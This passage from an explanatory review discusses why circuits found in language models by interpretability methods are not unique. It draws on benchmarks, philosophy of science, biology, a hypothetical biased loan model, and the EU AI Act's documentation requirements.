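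For trained models, researchers often judge a discovery method by comparing its results with circuits found by hand. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, tested their method partly by how well it ranked the attention heads in the manual circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring above other heads. It averaged 97% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Yet the manual IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three of Shi and colleagues' demanding tests. A high score shows that a method's results match what earlier researchers found, and a method that found an equally good but different circuit would score lower.

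A high score on MIB, a benchmark that compares discovery methods, also doesn't show that a method finds a unique circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, but circuits from methods in this family changed considerably when Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts.

### Changing the model or its parts

If ordinary models have too many overlapping routes, researchers could train models that have fewer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. According to Wu and colleagues, this made the circuits for individual tasks smaller. A smaller circuit can contain fewer unnecessary edges, and sparsity might also force a model to use one circuit for every version of a task.

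Wu and colleagues tested the second possibility on these models, which write computer code. They made prompts from several templates for two tasks: choosing between single and double quotation marks, and choosing between "else" and "elif". The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, and the two increases were similar for the quotation-mark task. The sparser models may simply have reused the same few components for many purposes. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the models also merged any algorithms.

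These results concern different prompts, so they don't show whether a sparse model has several circuits for the same prompts. A search that penalised overlap between circuits, like that of Chen and colleagues, could test this directly, and a sparse model's fewer connections should make a thorough search easier.

Another approach uses learned features as the circuit's nodes instead of heads and MLP blocks. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, each ideally with a clear meaning. Using features could separate functions that share a component, but the nodes then depend on how the researcher trains the autoencoder. If two autoencoders learn different features for the same model, their circuits have different nodes, and a researcher must decide which features correspond before calculating edge overlap.

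## May a discovered circuit be called the mechanism?

Finding a faithful circuit justifies saying that it is sufficient for the task under the test used. Calling it "the mechanism" usually also implies that the model relies on this circuit, that the circuit works the same way when nothing is ablated, or that it runs a particular algorithm. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, and they matter more for some uses of a circuit than for others.

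### Four meanings of "the mechanism"

| Meaning | What would test it | What a high faithfulness score shows |
|---|---|---|
| A subgraph sufficient for the task | Ablate everything outside it | That it is sufficient, for the prompts, ablation and measure used |
| A subgraph necessary for the task | Ablate it and leave the rest running | Nothing by itself |
| The parts that do the work in the intact model | Record and alter them while the rest of the model runs normally | Very little, because ablation can change what the remaining parts do |
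| The algorithm, at a chosen level of detail | Swap the values of its variables and compare the outputs | Which answers the algorithm gives, but not how it reaches them |

Even a circuit that is clearly sufficient can misrepresent the intact model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the attention heads that let a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right label. A set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, while a random set did far worse. The other heads must therefore be lowering the intact model's performance, so an explanation of that performance would have to include them.

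Necessity requires a second score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* pairs faithfulness with a completeness score, which measures what the model can still do without the circuit. Write m(M) for the full model's performance, m(M∖C) for everything except the circuit, and m(∅) for a fully ablated model. Then

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness uses the same scale, with the circuit's own performance in place of m(M∖C). An ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. In the toy OR gate, one branch alone scores 1 on both, because the other branch keeps the output on when the first is removed. The two branches together score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Using both scores, we would therefore reject either branch alone and accept the two together, but we would also accept a circuit that added any number of useless edges.

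Different circuits can pass both kinds of test in a language model. The subject–verb agreement circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models kept on average 90% to 94% of the full model's accuracy, and removing a circuit left an accuracy of at most 0.89%. But in Pythia-1.4b, circuits for words of similar frequency had an average overlap of 0.59. Removing any one of these circuits can break the behaviour if they all share some edges that the model needs for it.

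Neither score shows how a component behaves in the intact model. For example, the only attention head in the three-edge IOI circuit seems to help produce the right name, but in the intact model it works against that name. The algorithm also remains uncertain, since each perfect XOR circuit that Méloux and colleagues found could be interpreted as logic gates in hundreds of ways.

Some recent papers word their claims accordingly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests whether a selected set of heads is more useful than expected by chance, and adds that passing this test "neither establishes minimality or uniqueness". It makes separate claims about the set's causal effect, the statistical result and the set's reuse in other settings.

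### Must an explanation be unique?

Chen and colleagues use the term Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis for the assumption that each of a model's functions has a unique or nearly unique internal mechanism. They say this assumption is largely implicit, and they infer it from how researchers write and how benchmarks work. Some benchmarks score a search by how closely it recovers a single planted circuit, and others reward the smallest circuit that performs well. These practices are weak evidence that researchers believe in uniqueness, since a researcher might prefer small circuits only because they are easier to read.

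In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas calls it "a flawed enterprise" to interpret internal features and gradients when different internals can produce the same behaviour. Two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients, so an explanation based on gradients may be arbitrary. Srinivas proposes constraining models during training, for example by making them smoother, so that their internals are less arbitrary.

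This argument concerns different models that behave alike, whereas the circuits here are parts of one model with fixed weights. Constraining training might still reduce the number of explanations, but evidence from small networks is mixed. Training on several tasks reduced the number, while methods that encourage sparsity had little effect.

Mahale requires agreement for a narrower purpose, auditing, and argues that "an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion". Two auditors could meet this standard with different circuits if both circuits supported the same conclusion about the system.

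Pragmatists judge an explanation by what it lets people predict and control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contrasts this view with the search for the "one true" algorithm, which it attributes to mechanistic interpretability. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, and asks researchers to specify which questions the stand-in should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. In a circuit search, the question might be which name the model prefers on IOI prompts when edges outside the circuit carry corrupted values. The permitted forms would be sets of edges, and the error measure might be KL divergence.

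Two circuits with the same error are equally good for answering those questions. They may still imply different answers to other questions, which is why *Dead Salmons* treats non-identifiability as a deeper problem than sampling noise. A pragmatist can accept several circuits for one purpose but has to test them again before using them for another.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress on proxy tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested. Simple activation steering, which changes behaviour by adding a vector to the model's activations, was more effective there than complex methods. Steering can succeed without anyone identifying a unique circuit, but its success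 supports conclusions only about situations that resemble the proxy task.

Pluralists hold that several explanations can be true at once. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one correct decomposition regardless of what a researcher wants to explain. Biologists describe a neuron firing as a single step in one mechanism and as the result of ion channels opening and closing in another, and neither description is more real. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder may split a model's activations into more or fewer features depending on its settings. Williams and colleagues suggest that these different decompositions may suit different purposes, though researchers often treat the variation as a problem.

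Pluralism works well for descriptions at different levels. It also allows two circuits at the same level to each be sufficient, since "A can do the task alone" and "B can do the task alone" are compatible. But it can't reconcile "the intact model relies on A and not B" with "the intact model relies on B and not A", because those claims concern the same model at the same level of detail, and at most one of them is true.

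### One realisation of many, or one sample?

Chen and colleagues call each circuit "one valid realisation among many". In their view, the model contains several competing and partly redundant mechanisms, all active in normal use. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a discovered circuit as a sample from an equivalence class of interchangeable subgraphs. On that account, the different circuits may all be partial views of one computation.

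Finding another circuit may reveal another mechanism if Chen and colleagues are right, but if Bayat Makou and colleagues are right, it mainly helps to distinguish the stable edges from those that the search could have replaced.

The best support for the second view comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who repeated the circuit search with new words of similar frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches. But across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on another search's prompts was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own search's prompts.

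"Equivalence class" is nevertheless a strong term, because in mathematics, if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee this, since A and B might differ by two points, B and C by two, and A and C by four. Equivalence also depends on the test prompts. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with common words did noticeably worse on rare words than circuits found with rare words did, so the two groups are interchangeable only for some prompts.

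### Physics: two theories, one set of predictions

Philosophers of science use the term contrastive underdetermination for cases in which the evidence supports two or more rival theories equally well. Classical mechanics offers a possible example. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian method starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, written in terms of position x and velocity v:

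L = ½mv² − ½kx²

The Hamiltonian method starts from the sum of the two energies, written in terms of position and momentum p:

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

The first method gives one equation for the weight's acceleration, and the second gives a pair of equations for how its position and momentum change. Both predict the same motion, so no measurement of the weight could favor either method. The relation p = mv converts one description into the other. Philosophers disagree about whether these are two theories or two ways of writing the same theory.

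The closest match in a neural network is the letter-pair circuit of Geiger and colleagues. One description of the circuit uses the variables P and the final answer, another uses P and Q, and a reversible change of variables converts one description into the other.

Circuits with different edges fit the comparison less well. They agree only on the tested prompts and under a particular ablation, and there is no general rule for translating one into another. Researchers also have far better access to a network than physicists have to nature, because they can read every weight, record every activation and overwrite any of them. A recording can reveal that a circuit depends on a head that is silent in the intact model. Limited computing power still prevents researchers from running every prompt or testing every combination of ablations. But even complete records wouldn't determine which of the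 four meanings of "mechanism" a researcher should use.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-uniqueness that need different remedies. In underspecification, there is too little evidence to distinguish the candidate explanations, and restricting which explanations are permitted can help. In overdetermination, several causal routes are each enough to produce the behaviour, and researchers need more targeted interventions. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian methods fit neither case because they describe the same motion rather than separate causal routes.

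### Neuroscience: which parts belong to a mechanism?

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. For example, damage to the hippocampus impairs memory, and giving someone a memory task changes activity in the hippocampus. In a language model, a researcher can do the first kind of experiment by ablating the part, and the second by recording its activations on prompts that do and don't call for the behaviour.

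This test concerns the intact model, so a circuit can't pass merely by working in isolation. It correctly excludes a fully dormant backup head, because the task doesn't activate it and removing it changes nothing. But it also wrongly excludes active components that are redundant. Removing either branch of the OR gate alone has no effect, so neither branch passes. A researcher would have to remove both together to discover their role.

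The result also depends on the comparison text. The activations of Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital cities barely vary between questions about capitals, so the neurons would fail the second half of the test if the comparison were another such question, but might pass if it were unrelated text.

Critics of Craver's test object that nobody can change the behaviour of a whole without also changing its parts, so the second experiment isn't an independent intervention. This is less of a problem in a network, where the researcher changes the prompt and reads the effect on each component. But with access to every component, the researcher finds that most change at least slightly with the prompt, and that most ablations change the logits at least slightly. The researcher therefore needs a threshold for deciding which ones count as parts of the mechanism.

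### Biology: different parts with the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues compare the variety of circuits to degeneracy in biology, which Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined in 2001 as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. In the genetic code, for example, six different three-letter sequences specify the amino acid leucine. Edelman and Gally distinguished degeneracy from redundancy, in which identical elements perform the same function. Degenerate elements can behave differently from one another in other conditions.

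The idea fits attention heads fairly well. Several heads in GPT-2 small have different weights but copy the same name. It fits whole circuits less well, because two circuits may be overlapping selections from a single computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore separate three sources of variation:

- an unstable search, which returns different edges when repeated
- several minimal subgraphs that work equally well
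- degeneracy in the model itself, which has several independent pathways.

They find direct support for the first two but not for the third. Evidence for the third would require ablating several circuits together. The low-overlap IOI circuits don't provide it, because removing one of them already makes the model fail.

Bayat Makou and colleagues liken the edges found for only one group of words to spandrels, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for features that arise as by-products of evolution. This second biological comparison is looser because a spandrel is itself a by-product, whereas the edges were already in the model and only their selection is a by-product of the search.

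### Two circuits, two purposes

Suppose a model approves a loan if at least one of two branches is active. One branch responds to a high income and the other to the applicant being a man. In the test data, every high earner is a man and every low earner is a woman.

| Applicant | In the test data? | Full model | Income branch alone | Gender branch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, man | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
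| Low income, woman | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| High income, woman | No | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Low income, man | No | Approve | Reject | Approve |

Both branches are perfectly faithful on the test data and equally good for predicting decisions about similar applicants, but only the gender branch shows that the model uses gender. An auditor who found only the income branch might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't. An engineer trying to remove the bias would also need the gender branch to know what to delete.

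More varied test data would reveal that neither branch is enough. In a language model, though, researchers may not know which variations to include.

Chen, Yang and colleagues found noising-only and combined circuits in GPT-2 small that differ in a similar way. Where the two are about equally faithful, either can show which parts are able to do the task, but the combined circuits are better for removing a behaviour because deleting them impairs it more.

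### Predicting and editing behaviour

Non-uniqueness matters little for prediction if the alternative circuits agree on the new inputs, as they usually do when those inputs closely resemble the old ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten unrelated words from their copying prompts and found a new circuit in Pythia-160m that had an overlap of 0.54 with the original. The new circuit was 82.7% accurate on the shortened prompts and 80.4% on the full-length ones, while the original circuit scored 88.9% and 92.4%.

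Larger changes to the task are riskier. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that in most pairs of task variants, the circuit for at least one variant failed on the other. A researcher can always run the full model on a new input, so a circuit is most useful for prediction if it can be used to predict failures on inputs that nobody has tried. Two circuits that agree on every tested prompt may lead to different predictions about those failures.

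How non-uniqueness affects editing depends on the goal. If several groups of neurons can each change an answer, as in Yavuz's experiments, an engineer can choose the group with the fewest side effects. Removing a behaviour is harder, because any alternative route left in place may preserve it.

Removing a circuit may also affect other behaviours. Li and Subramani found that some circuits for Boolean logic and IOI in Gemma-2 models contained exactly the same components. Deleting one circuit would delete the other, even though the tasks have little in common. More detailed circuits might separate the two tasks.

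*GKnow* (2026) found a related overlap while studying gender bias and factual knowledge of gender in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful on a pronoun task than that task's own circuit. Deleting the stereotype circuit might therefore damage the model's use of pronouns. The faithfulness score can't confirm this, since it shows that the circuit is enough for the pronoun task but not that the model needs it. Testing this would require ablating the circuit and measuring performance on both tasks.

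### Showing that a behaviour is absent

Non-uniqueness is most a problem when someone wants to show that a model doesn't do something. For example, a faithful circuit with no gender component shows that the model could make its decisions without gender, but another circuit in the model may still use gender. Finding a second or third circuit without gender doesn't rule this out.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that ablating a suspected component may not help, because a redundant pathway can hide its effect. A component may also become active only on prompts outside the test set. Testing behaviour directly, such as by changing only the applicant's gender and checking whether the decision changes, avoids having to choose a circuit, but it covers only the inputs tested. Ruling out every pathway requires a proof about the whole network, and current verification software can't provide one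 for large language models.

### Documenting a system for a regulator

Mahale quotes two provisions of the EU's AI Act. One requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The other gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

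Non-uniqueness harms this use if different circuits lead to different documents. When Mahale reduced each IOI circuit to a statement of whether early, middle or late layers mattered most, 47.9% of usable settings gave early layers and 43.6% gave late ones. A provider could therefore support either answer by choosing reasonable settings. Even the simplest statement written for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, differed in 39.5% of pairs. Neither kind of statement met Mahale's criterion for filing.

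Mahale considers the early-layer and late-layer statements contradictory, which they are if each is meant to identify where most of the computation happens. But in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described, earlier heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other name, so both groups of layers can matter. A document that described these steps might be more stable than one that named the most important layers, and it would be closer to the "general logic" that the Act requires. Mahale's study didn't test descriptions of this kind.
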